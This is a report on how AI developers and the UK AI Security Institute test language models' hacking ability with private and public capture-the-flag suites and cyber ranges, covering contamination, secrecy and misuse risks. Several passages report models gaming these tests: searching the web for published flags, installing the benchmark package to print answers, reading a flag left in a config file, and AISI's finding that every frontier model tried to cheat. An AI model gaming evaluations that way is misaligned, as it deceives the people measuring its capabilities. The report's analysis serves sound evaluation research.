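# Private cyber test suites at AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute

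## What private cyber test suites are and who keeps them

A private cyber test suite is a set of hacking tasks whose contents the tester does not publish. AI developers and government institutes give these tasks to language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, to find out how far a model could get in breaking into computer systems. The main keepers are the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. All four also use public benchmarks, which anyone can download and run. A developer reports the results in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model to describe its capabilities, risks and safety tests. Outsiders with access to the model can rerun the public tests, but for the private ones they have only a score and a short description.

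### A capture-the-flag task from start to finish

Most of these suites use the format of capture-the-flag competitions, which security people have played since the early 1990s. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a hacking exercise in which the player must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately vulnerable system.

To test whether a model can recognise weak encryption, a tester might write a small program that moves every letter of a message the same number of places along the alphabet. The tester runs it on a line containing "flag{blue-teapot}" and puts the program and the scrambled output in a folder. The model gets the folder, a command line on an isolated machine, and a one-sentence instruction to find the flag in the encrypted message. A capable model lists the files, reads the program, identifies the fixed shift, writes a few lines of code to undo it and submits the resulting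 string. A checking program compares that string with the stored answer and gives the model 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Real tasks are far harder, but they have the same parts. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) specifies each task by a description, a set of starter files and an evaluator that checks the answer. If the target is a live server, the model may also get a copy of the server's files with a dummy flag in it. The real flag is only on the server, so the model has to carry out the attack as well as understand it. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk on the institute's own tests, describes the format's main attraction as grading by string match, which requires no human judgement. The drawback is that a model that did nine tenths of the work scores the same as one that did nothing. *Cybench* therefore also splits its tasks into subtasks with separate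 answers, so a model can earn partial credit.

A language model on its own only produces text, so testers run it inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. In Cybench, the model writes a command, and the scaffold runs it on a Linux machine stocked with security tools and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of turns. A CTF score reflects both the model and the scaffold, so changing the scaffold can change the score. When Zhang and colleagues gave two models a fuller terminal or web search instead of the standard set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse.

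It also depends on the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a word or part of one). AISI's post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task for the institute's long-running trend and up to 100 million for its larger simulations. AISI keeps the smaller budget to make old and new models comparable, and accepts that it understates what the new ones can do.

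Then there is the number of attempts. Testers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds; pass@1 is the average success rate of single attempts. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that solves a task one time in five has a pass@1 of 20% and a pass@4 of about 59%. Both numbers are honest. Pass@k is closer to the position of an attacker who can keep trying, and pass@1 says more about reliability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives both for one of its benchmarks, but a reader who sees only one figure needs to know which it is.

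### How a cyber range differs

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out an attack of many linked steps. Ghanem says AISI moved towards ranges because of what CTFs leave out. A typical CTF consists of a few Linux containers that are all visible to each other. It has few false trails, requires little patient exploration and usually has no monitoring for intruders. Its goal is to find a string, whereas a real attacker wants to steal data or make a machine do something. AISI built its ranges from full virtual machines, which let it mix operating systems, isolate parts of the network and check whether an attack had the intended effect.

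AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four segments, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The model starts without login credentials and must reach a protected database and extract its data. The attack has 32 steps, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups into nine milestones, so a model's progress can be measured even if it stalls halfway. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

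AISI's published estimates of how long a human expert would need to complete the corporate range differ. The abstract of *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's research paper on the two ranges, estimates 14 hours, while AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, gives 20. Both ranges are also easier than many real networks. AISI assumes that the attacker already has a foothold inside, no defenders respond, and the model loses nothing by setting off alarms. A completed run is therefore evidence about small, poorly defended networks, and AISI interprets it that way.

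### The public benchmarks

Cybench contains 40 tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Zhang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. The tasks and code are free to download, and Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a ready-to-run version, includes all but one task, which was left out because of its licence. NYU CTF Bench is larger and draws only on New York University's yearly student competition. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024), in *NYU CTF Bench*, started from 568 past challenges and kept the 200 that they could confirm still worked. They store the correct flag with each task's other details but hide it from the model.

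*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 real flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. All of the flaws were already public and fixed. The model gets the vulnerable code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that repaired it, and has to build a working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control of the software. Sixteen automatically checked flags record how far it gets, from reaching the faulty code to running code of its own. Lee and Brumley limit each attempt to 300 turns rather than by cost, because a cost limit would penalise models whose makers charge more per token. Since the model is given the flaw's location, the benchmark measures skill at exploiting flaws and gives little evidence of skill at finding them.

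### Four things that go by the name "private"

Even in 2024, the test sets that mattered most for safety decisions were not public. Zhang and colleagues noted that OpenAI and AISI had CTF sets that nobody else could easily run. Testers have since used "private" and "internal" to describe at least four arrangements, which vary widely in how well they protect a test.

Some private suites consist of newly written, unpublished tasks. AISI commissioned its first custom CTFs before it adapted any public ones because, according to Ghanem, it thought it understood the risks it wanted to model better than competition organisers did. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench is another example, with 22 CTF-style challenges on software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems. Solutions to such tasks don't circulate unless somebody leaks them. But no crowd of competitors has tried the tasks either, so the tester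 has to find and time human experts to learn how hard they are. AISI keeps its tasks private but shares Inspect Cyber, the software it uses to set up its CTFs and ranges.

Keeping only the selection of public tasks private is much weaker protection. The tester picks challenges from past competitions, may adapt them, and does not disclose the list. AISI has done this alongside its custom work, and OpenAI's early CTF set drew on competitions at high-school, university and professional level. Past competitions also provide human results for comparison. But players often post their solutions online, so a model may have been trained on them even if the list of tasks is unpublished.

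Other sets consist of recently disclosed flaws. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an internal version of ExploitBench, which the company built because of concerns about contamination. It uses 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the tested model's knowledge cutoff. The flaws are public, so only their date protects the test, provided that the model cannot search the web while it works. That protection ends with the first model whose training data extend past that summer.

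Finally, a contractor may own the set. Irregular, a security company, tests models on what it calls a proprietary platform. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes three suites: Atomic Challenges are narrow tasks, CyScenarioBench combines many stages into one operation, and FrontierCyber sets goals against real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Outside ownership does not show whether the developer has seen the tasks. Irregular ran the Astra tests itself, but *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, also by Irregular, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as users of its suite.

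The four arrangements overlap, since a contractor's set can consist of newly written tasks. Contractors also write tasks for other organizations' suites. The Decoder reports that Irregular and another firm, Crystal Peak Security, helped build AISI's advanced CTFs, and on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* page, AISI credits SpecterOps with designing and building its ranges. Both count as AISI's newly written tasks because AISI runs them and publishes the scores. The distinction between public and private can also be unclear. OpenAI lists SRE-Bench among its public benchmarks, although the benchmark's makers built it from 19 privately developed programs.

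### From a score to a capability threshold

The big developers have each published a safety framework that names capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for hacking. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers) in many hardened, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, collects the wording as of January 2026. Anthropic's threshold was then the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated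 destructive attacks, and Google DeepMind's was enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale.

None of these definitions contains a test score. A developer runs its suites and judges whether the results meet the definition. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used four public benchmarks, two internal sets, supervised trials against real software and Irregular's tests, and said it believed the model met the Critical threshold. The model's system card gives indicative pass marks for its biology tests, such as 31% on a set of virology questions, based on experts' scores. It gives no comparable mark for any cyber test, so the cyber rating cannot be derived from the scores alone.

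The Frontier Model Forum defends using judgement rather than pass marks, arguing that a single test is unlikely to settle the matter, but it concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. Outside critics are harsher. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) objects that many thresholds rely on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios alone and are only weakly connected to evidence of real harm. A model that breaks into a hardened system has shown that it can, but one that fails may have lacked a better scaffold or a larger budget, which is why OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. A finding that a model is below the threshold therefore depends more on the quality of the hidden tasks, and of the attempt to solve them, than a finding that it is above.

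The verdict affects how a model is released. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, and at first limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Under OpenAI's framework, a Critical rating calls for safeguards during development as well as at release. AISI, by contrast, has no product to hold back, and it publishes its scores partly to help governments prepare.

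### Why the tasks stay secret, and who holds them

Testers give three reasons for keeping test suites private. The first is contamination, which can raise a model's score if its training data included a task or its solution, or if it found the solution online during the test. The second is misuse, since a realistic task may describe an attack that still works. OpenAI withholds the names of the software in Sandbox Bench because all but one of the flaws in that software are zero-days. The third is saturation, when models pass so many tasks that testers can no longer use the suite to tell them apart. Testers therefore write harder tasks and keep them private, hoping they will take longer to saturate.

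Saturation is a better reason for writing new tasks than for keeping tasks private. OpenAI kept its internal CTF set private and still had to retire it because it was saturated.

| Organisation | Private sets of its own | Part played by contractors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Newly written tasks; a set rebuilt from recently disclosed flaws; an internal CTF set, now retired | Irregular tests models on suites that it owns |
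| Anthropic | In-house tests | Uses Irregular's suite |
| Google DeepMind | Newly written in-house tasks | None listed |
| AISI | Newly written CTFs and cyber ranges; adapted competition tasks | Irregular and Crystal Peak Security helped write CTFs; SpecterOps built ranges |
| Irregular | Narrow tasks, multi-stage scenarios, and goals set against real software and hardware | Is itself the contractor |

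## How public cyber tasks leak into models, and what secret tasks correct

Contamination can come from training data or from web lookups during a test. Cutting off internet access stops the lookups but doesn't affect what the model already remembers. A task whose solution has never been public guards against both, at least at first. How much this changes a score is harder to establish than it appears from the headline numbers.

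### From a competition to the training data

When a capture-the-flag competition ends, players publish write-ups explaining how they solved each challenge, often with their code and sometimes with the flag itself. Competition archives and code-sharing sites keep copies. A developer that later gathers training text from the web collects these pages too. The model is trained to predict their text, and may become able to reproduce a flag or, more usefully, the trick needed to solve the challenge. If a tester then picks that challenge for a benchmark, the answer is already in the model's training data.

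Leakage is hard to avoid when challenges predate a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. NYU CTF Bench draws on competitions from 2017 to 2023. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) compares those years with the cutoffs of three models. The cutoffs were April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 for GPT-4.1 and early 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the training data of all three could include material about every challenge in the benchmark.

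Word-for-word recall of flags seems to be rare, though. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 tasks from four public CTF sets, including Cybench. In 127 cases, the flag appeared in the model's reasoning but never in the target system's output. Human reviewers judged that the model had worked out the flag in 115 of these cases and recalled it from memory in nine, which is less than 1% of all the flags the models recovered. The count misses a subtler form of contamination, in which the model remembers the method and then carries out the attack. The transcript can look just like one in which the model found the method by itself.

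Lee and Brumley discuss this problem for ExploitBench, whose 41 browser-engine flaws all have public histories. Their grader changes the memory layout between rounds, so an exploit with fixed addresses copied from a write-up fails. They found 429 submissions with fixed addresses, some of them guesses, and none earned credit. This protects against pasted answers but not remembered methods. Lee and Brumley saw models draw on known techniques, which they compare to what a human exploit researcher does. They don't claim to have ruled out memorisation.

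Whether a remembered method should count depends on what the score is for. Old exploits still work on computers that nobody has updated, so recall is part of the danger to those systems. But recall is much weaker evidence of how well a model would exploit a flaw that nobody has written about, which is the ability that matters for a threshold defined by zero-days.

### Looking the answer up during the test

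The other route needs only a command line with internet access. The model searches for the challenge by name, downloads a write-up, scans it for text in the flag's format and submits what it finds. The checking program awards the point because it only compares strings.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found runs like this in its own Cybench logs. GPT-5 succeeded this way three times and o3 once, while CAISI identified no cases among the other models, most of which were weaker. Hamin and Edelman, who presented the findings for CAISI in November 2025, reported that at least 0.3% of the Cybench logs contained a successful lookup. Using a benchmark released after the model doesn't prevent this, because the answer only has to be online on the day of the test.

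The rate can be far higher if the scaffold encourages searching. Lee and colleagues added a web search tool to D-CIPHER, a scaffold in which one copy of the model plans and another carries out the steps. They instructed it to start every task with a search, as human competitors often do. On 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They then found 71 cheating attempts in the logs. In 63, the model copied a flag from an outside source, and in the other eight it used a write-up. In one run it installed the benchmark's software package, which contains all the flags, and printed the one it needed.

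If the version with web search ran on the same three models as the original, the percentages correspond to 130 solved tasks out of 540 combinations of model and task, up from 68. The gain of 62 is smaller than the number of cheating attempts, 71, so copying could account for all of it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that web search made the models any better at hacking.

Testers can stop a model from looking up solutions by running the test offline. OpenAI did this for ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 exploit-writing challenges, using an updated version that keeps the model off the internet throughout. Lee and colleagues object that real attackers use the web, so a model without it can't show its full ability. With a newly written private task, the tester can leave the web on because there is no solution online to find.

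Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the test environment contains the answer. CAISI discovered that models had found a Cybench flag in a configuration file, where somebody had left it by accident. OpenAI had a similar problem with a private biology test, in which the model had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. The data were proprietary and the instructions did not give the number of correct answers, but some interim versions of the model inferred it from a setting whose name included "single_true". OpenAI has since retired the test, partly for this reason.

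Every frontier model that AISI tested tried to cheat in its cyber evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Milner and colleagues read transcripts to see how models obtained each flag and found a demonstrated exploit behind only 62% to 87% of recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Memorization explains very few of the other flags, so models would probably still have obtained most of them without a demonstrated exploit if the tasks had been secret.

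### A comparison with live competitions

The CTFusion study is the most direct attempt to compare reused tasks with fresh ones. Lee and colleagues entered AI models in live hacking competitions, before anyone had published a solution. Giving each model its own account would have filled the scoreboard with artificial teams, but if all the models shared one account, a challenge that one had solved would show as solved for the rest.

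CTFusion puts a relay program between the models and the competition, so the organisers see a single team. The relay keeps a separate record for each model, forwards the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later submissions itself, so every model attempts every challenge from scratch.

Lee and colleagues chose five of the 192 online competitions listed for January to August 2025 that were technically suitable and varied in content. They ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Each combination of model and scaffold had up to three attempts at a task, with about $3 of model usage per attempt, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. They applied the same rules to the 180 older tasks.

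The average was 14.4% on the older tasks and 6.3% in the live competitions. All six combinations did better on the older tasks. The best combination, GPT-4.1 in EnIGMA, scored 19.44% on the older tasks and 9.66% live. In this case, the reused benchmark ranked the three models in the same order as the live competitions did, even if it overstated what they could do.

The drop of more than half from the older score may not all be due to memorisation. Lee and colleagues first compared the difficulty of the two sets, using the weights that CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, assigns to events based on participation, results and community votes. The average weight was 31.64 for the older events and 39.64 for the live ones. They call the two sets broadly comparable, but the live average is a quarter higher, and harder competitions would produce lower scores even without memorisation. An event's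 weight is also only a rough guide to the difficulty of its individual tasks.

As another check, Lee and colleagues told GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, running in D-CIPHER, to use no prior knowledge of the assignment and to rely on reasoning alone. The number of solved tasks fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop largely to contamination, but it is hard to put much weight on this.

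A model cannot turn off its memory of particular texts, and the instruction may have made it withhold ordinary security knowledge or give up sooner. A difference of fourteen tasks is also small for systems whose results vary from run to run.

Lee and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive, say that they can't separate difficulty from contamination, and treat the live scores as rough estimates because nobody can rerun a competition. If the live tasks were somewhat harder, as the weights indicate, contamination accounts for less than the full gap of about eight points. A better-controlled design would have used later rounds of the same New York University competition, held after the models' cutoffs, which would have kept the organisers and style of task the same.

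### Why OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench

OpenAI faced the same question with much higher stakes, because its tests of GPT-6 Astra helped it decide whether to rate the model Critical. ExploitBench had still looked difficult in May 2026. Lee and Brumley reported that month that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, could exploit 18 of the benchmark's 41 flaws to run code of its own choosing. None of the eight publicly available models did this with even one flaw in the standard scaffold. In September, Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

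OpenAI warned in the system card that exposure to historical flaws may have inflated this result. In one example it gave, Astra received the description and patch of a flaw catalogued in 2023 but failed to build a working exploit for it. Astra then recalled a different flaw in the same engine, catalogued in 2024, sketched a technique based on that one and got its code to run. ExploitBench awards full credit for code execution, so a run like this can count as a complete success even though the model never exploited the assigned flaw.

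Because of this concern, OpenAI built its internal version with 20 V8 flaws from 13 stable Chrome releases. The flaws were disclosed between June and August 2026, too late for write-ups of them to be in Astra's training data. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days, which it could not have learned about from write-ups.

The system card shows the new results in a chart. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the numbers, along with those for the company's previous frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 5.5% on the new set in runs limited to 300 turns, a limit that OpenAI says held the model back. It scored 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits.

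| Model | Public ExploitBench | June–August 2026 set | Drop in points | Share of public score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% | 61.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, fewer limits | 78.5% | 11.5% | 67.0 | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 300 turns | 78.5% | 5.5% | 73.0 | 7% |

Astra's 61-point fall may not all be due to memorisation. Using the fairer figure of 11.5%, Sol fell by 67 points, about as much as Astra. Both models would fall like this if they had memorised a great deal about the older flaws, but also if the new tasks were harder.

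The new tasks are probably harder. The public benchmark runs the JavaScript engine outside the browser, while the new one also includes official Chrome releases for Linux. OpenAI says some of the 20 flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions, so even a perfect attacker might not score 100%.

The scoring also differs, which may matter most. On the public set, OpenAI combines five attempts at each flaw and gives partial credit for progress. It describes the new results as rates of code execution. If the new score were the share of the 20 flaws a model had exploited, it would be a multiple of 5%. Neither 39.0% nor 11.5% is, so these figures are almost certainly averages over repeated attempts.

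That makes a large difference. Suppose that each of Astra's attempts had a 39% chance of success on every flaw, independently of the others. Five attempts would then succeed at least once on

1 − (1 − 0.39)^5 ≈ 92%

of the flaws. At the other extreme, Astra might always succeed on some flaws and never on the rest, and extra attempts would add almost nothing. Under the public set's rule of combining five attempts, Astra's score on the new flaws could therefore lie anywhere from about 39% to 92%, and its drop anywhere from 8 to 61 points. The same calculation for Sol gives a range from about 12% to 46%, before any partial credit. The published figures can't reveal how much of either drop is contamination.

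Astra's 39% on the new flaws is still evidence of ability, even without a comparison to the public set, because write-ups of those flaws cannot have raised the score. The new set also separates the two models better. On the public benchmark, Astra gets the maximum score of 100 and Sol gets 78.5, while on the new flaws Astra succeeds more than three times as often as Sol.

### What a gap between two sets can measure

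The general rule fits in one line. Let P be a model's score on a public set and S its score on a secret or newer set. Let p and s be the scores it would have got on those sets if it had never met any of the tasks or their solutions, and let c be the amount by which contamination raised the public score. If the secret set is clean, then S = s and

P − S = (p − s) + c

The gap equals c only if p and s are equal, that is, if the two sets are equally difficult for that model under the same scoring rule, scaffold and token budget. Nobody can observe p directly once the public tasks have leaked, so a tester has to argue that the two sets match from other evidence, such as how long human experts took on each.

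Comparing tasks from before and after a model's cutoff makes the match in difficulty more plausible. The tester takes tasks from a single source, sorts them by the date their solutions became public and looks for a sudden drop in the model's scores at the cutoff. Difficulty may drift over the years, but there is no particular reason for it to jump at one model's cutoff.

Adding a model with an earlier cutoff strengthens the test, because any given batch of tasks is the same for both models. Imagine that an older model's data end in December and a newer model's data end the following June, and that they score as follows (the numbers are invented):

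| When solutions became public | Older model | Newer model | Newer model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before December | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
| January to June | 40% | 62% | 22 points |
| After June | 38% | 49% | 11 points |

Only the newer model's training data could have included material about the middle batch, and its lead there is 11 or 12 points larger than in the other two batches. That excess is an estimate of how much contamination raised the newer model's score. The estimate assumes that a change in difficulty would not alter the newer model's lead very much, but the batches don't have to be equally hard.

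OpenAI's published totals don't allow this full comparison, but they show that Astra led Sol by 21.5 points on the public set and by 27.5 on the new one. If Astra had gained much more from memory than Sol, its lead should have shrunk on the new flaws, but it grew. This is no evidence against a boost that both models shared, and only weak evidence against a special advantage for Astra, because the public set caps its score at 100% and the scoring rules differ.

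Cutoff dates have their own weaknesses. Outsiders have to trust the developer's date, and later stages of training may use newer data than the main stage. With open-source software, the fix for a flaw can also appear in the public code before anyone announces the flaw.

### How a private set stops being held out

A newly written private task starts with no solution in circulation, but a successful run by a model leaves a log with a complete worked solution, including the flag. Any run also sends the task's description and files to the servers that host the model. When a developer runs its own suite, the company that assembles the training data also holds those logs, and only internal rules keep them out of that data. An outside tester who uses the model through the developer's servers faces a similar risk, unless a contract limits what the developer may keep.

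Testers then reuse the tasks so they can compare models on the same test. Irregular, for example, ran the 226 challenges of its FrontierCyber suite on both Sol and Astra. Each round produces more logs. Reuse can also weaken a test even if no task text enters the training data. If a developer's staff learn which kinds of task a model fails, they can aim the next round of training at those weaknesses, or pick the version of the model that happens to score best. The suite then partly measures how well they have tuned the model to it.

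Using contractors means more copies of the tasks and more people who know the answers. A firm that writes tests for several clients might also use the same idea twice. If one client trains a model on its version, the training data will contain a near-copy of the other client's private task, and neither client may know.

Near-twins can also arise without any leak. Developers train models on tasks that a program can check, and hacking challenges suit this well. Milner and colleagues describe CTF-Dojo, a collection of 658 challenges built automatically from public material. Training models on 486 successful runs raised their scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. Lee and Brumley designed ExploitBench so that developers can use the same environment for training and testing, and they do not reserve its flaws for testing. A model that has practised on many flaws in one browser engine will do better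 on a private task about the same engine, even if it has never seen the flaw in that task.

Whether this counts as contamination is debatable, since the model has acquired the skill. But the score is misleading if a tester treats it as a sign of ability on unfamiliar software. OpenAI handles a similar problem in its tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of the test prompts come from an attacking model that OpenAI did not use to generate training data. A tester could divide a cyber suite in the same way and score tasks that resemble the training environments separately from tasks that don't.

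### What canary strings and data-retention terms prevent

A canary string is a long random string that a benchmark's creators put in its files, along with a request that AI developers exclude any document containing it from their training data. This keeps the files out only if developers apply the filter. The string can also help show whether a model was trained on the files. A model that completes the string when given the first half almost certainly was, but failing to complete it doesn't rule this out.

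The filter misses most of the material that matters for CTFs. Players write their solutions in their own words and have no reason to include the canary string. The string is also likely to be missing from news of software flaws, paraphrased tasks and near-identical tasks in training environments. Filtering training data also can't stop models from looking up answers during a test, as they did in the web search experiment when they downloaded flags. For a private suite, a canary string is a secondary protection that helps only after the files have leaked.

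OpenAI offers Zero Data Retention for Astra to eligible API customers. Under such terms, the provider agrees not to store prompts or outputs after processing them. For an outside tester, this removes the main way a test run could later become training data.

Such an agreement doesn't cover the developer's tests of its own models, or the copies that testers and contractors keep. The task is also still exposed during the run, because the provider's computers have to process it, and the tester can't inspect those computers to confirm that nothing remains. The tester can avoid this problem with an open-weight model by running everything on its own machines, but with a closed model it has to trust the provider or use each task only once.

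## What publishing the tasks could give attackers and developers

The misuse argument for secrecy is that publishing a hacking task could help someone attack real systems. Its strength depends on what the tester would publish. A task usually comes with a target, instructions, a grading program and perhaps a reference solution, and every run adds a log of what the model tried. An attacker learns very little from a target with a well-known flaw, but a log of a model breaking into a current phone may contain a ready-made attack.

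### Worked solutions and logs

A tester can publish exploit-writing tasks without publishing working exploits, as the public benchmark *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) does. Its 898 tasks (869 in the updated version that OpenAI used) come from public records of software flaws, and the team included a flaw only after the software's maintainers had fixed it. Each task supplies an input that triggers the flaw, and the model has to turn it into a working exploit. For some Linux kernel flaws, a full exploit was already public, and the team cut it down to the part that triggers the flaw.

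Attackers could therefore assemble most of this material themselves. The models' successful exploits would help them more, because complete solutions to these tasks are not widely available. Wang and colleagues also warn that a skilled attacker could finish an exploit that a model left incomplete, so even logs of failed runs can be sensitive.

Such an exploit might not work against standard defences, which were switched off when the models did the tasks. When the team reran the solved tasks with defences on, Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The exploits that still work are a danger to computers that nobody has updated.

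Solutions to ordinary CTFs are less sensitive because players already publish them after each competition. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) also lists categories of challenge that frontier models reliably solve in live play, so someone with access to such a model has little use for solutions to those challenges.

### Flaws that nobody has fixed

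The misuse argument against publishing tasks is strongest for tests on current products. The clearest case is the suite in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, where models attack real phones, databases and other software without hints about where to look. In one challenge, the model controls an app without special permissions on a physical phone and must extract a file from the Downloads folder.

Irregular writes challenges that have no known solution, so no solution can leak until a model finds one. In one phone challenge, a model combined several flaws into a new attack that reached private information. Irregular is taking its initial findings through responsible disclosure, which means telling the vendor privately and allowing time for a fix before publishing details.

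The target and the goal reveal much less. Irregular names some of the software in the suite, including popular image libraries and databases. Results for individual tasks are more sensitive. If attackers learned that a model had taken control of a particular current program, they would know that a way to do it exists and where to look for it. The same reasoning applies to the software names that OpenAI withholds for Sandbox Bench.

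This reason for secrecy weakens with time. Wang and colleagues promise to withhold material on any new flaw until a patch is available or the standard 90 days have passed. Irregular points out that after disclosure, a challenge that used to measure discovery measures the use of a known flaw. Such a task has therefore lost much of its value as a secret test by the time a tester can publish it with fairly little risk.

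Irregular does not give misuse as a reason for keeping FrontierCyber private. It says it built the suite because models were saturating older benchmarks and public write-ups contaminate tests of known flaws. In its earlier post about scenario tests, Irregular cites saturation and the need for realism, and again does not mention misuse. Whatever the company's motives, the case for withholding FrontierCyber's logs comes from the disclosure process.

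Keeping a flaw secret protects people only if someone uses the time to fix it. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic's fellows programme, ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against simulated copies of 2,849 smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. None had a known flaw, and the models found two new ones. The team could find no way to contact the developer of one of the flawed contracts, and four days after the discovery an attacker independently used the same flaw to take about $1,000. Running GPT-5 once on all the contracts cost $3,476, which suggests that attackers can afford searches like this without using anyone else's test suite.

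### Environments that can train a model

A task environment can be useful to an attacker even if it contains no secret flaw, because it can help train a model to hack. That training requires many tasks, a way to reset them and an automatic check for success, all of which a good test suite includes. The model attempts each task repeatedly, the checker picks out the successful attempts, and training makes the model more likely to act as it did in those.

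The method works with public material, as the score gains reported in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) show. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) presents a way to train models for such tasks without a running environment.

These projects weaken the case for hiding a small set of ordinary CTFs, because another 20 or 30 tasks would add little to the hundreds already available. Realistic networks are scarcer and take more work to build, so publishing them could save an attacker more effort. But the attacker would still need a model whose weights they can train, and the computing power and skill to train it. A group with all three might be able to build its own networks.

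### What testers have already released

Google DeepMind published in-house challenges with its 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, by Phuong and colleagues. Inspect Evals distributes 13 of them, ready to run, as *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*. They cover standard skills such as cracking passwords, using off-the-shelf exploits and gaining higher privileges on a Linux machine. The maintainers replaced the flags in the public build files with placeholders so that web crawlers would not collect the flags. This protects against contamination but not misuse, since anyone can still download the working challenges.

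A much larger release followed in June 2026, when Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) published *AGENTCYBERRANGE*. It includes eight cyber ranges with 156 internal machines, and 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities. By their count, 18 of the vulnerabilities were zero-days, 56 were publicly known and 36 were flaws they had added themselves. They also released the software that runs the tests and checks the results. Some ranges include antivirus software, decoy machines and a simulated defender who reacts to suspicious activity. AISI's two best-known ranges have no active defenders, so ranges don't have to be kept secret to be realistic in this way.

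The team tested six models, giving each only a web address or an entry point to a network. Web tasks could take up to 150 steps and network tasks up to 500, and each had a two-hour limit. In the table, "average" is the mean success rate over three attempts, and "any" counts a task as solved if at least one of the three succeeded.

| Model | Web, average | Web, any | Networks, average | Networks, any |
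|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

Claude Opus 4.7's network scores exclude 12 attempts that it refused to continue. With more detailed hints, GPT-5.5's averages rose to 33.0% on the web tasks and 46.3% on the networks. Models often missed pages deep inside an application, and after breaking into a company wiki they failed to search it properly for passwords to other systems. All six models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the scores reflect what models could do in mid-2026 and don't show what the strongest models can do now.

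Liu and colleagues reported the zero-days to the developers before including them in the benchmark. In some cases, they waited for a fix and then classed the flaw as publicly known. They do not say whether developers had fixed all 18 remaining zero-days before the release. If any was still unfixed, the benchmark's optional hints would have been useful to an attacker, because they identify the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw.

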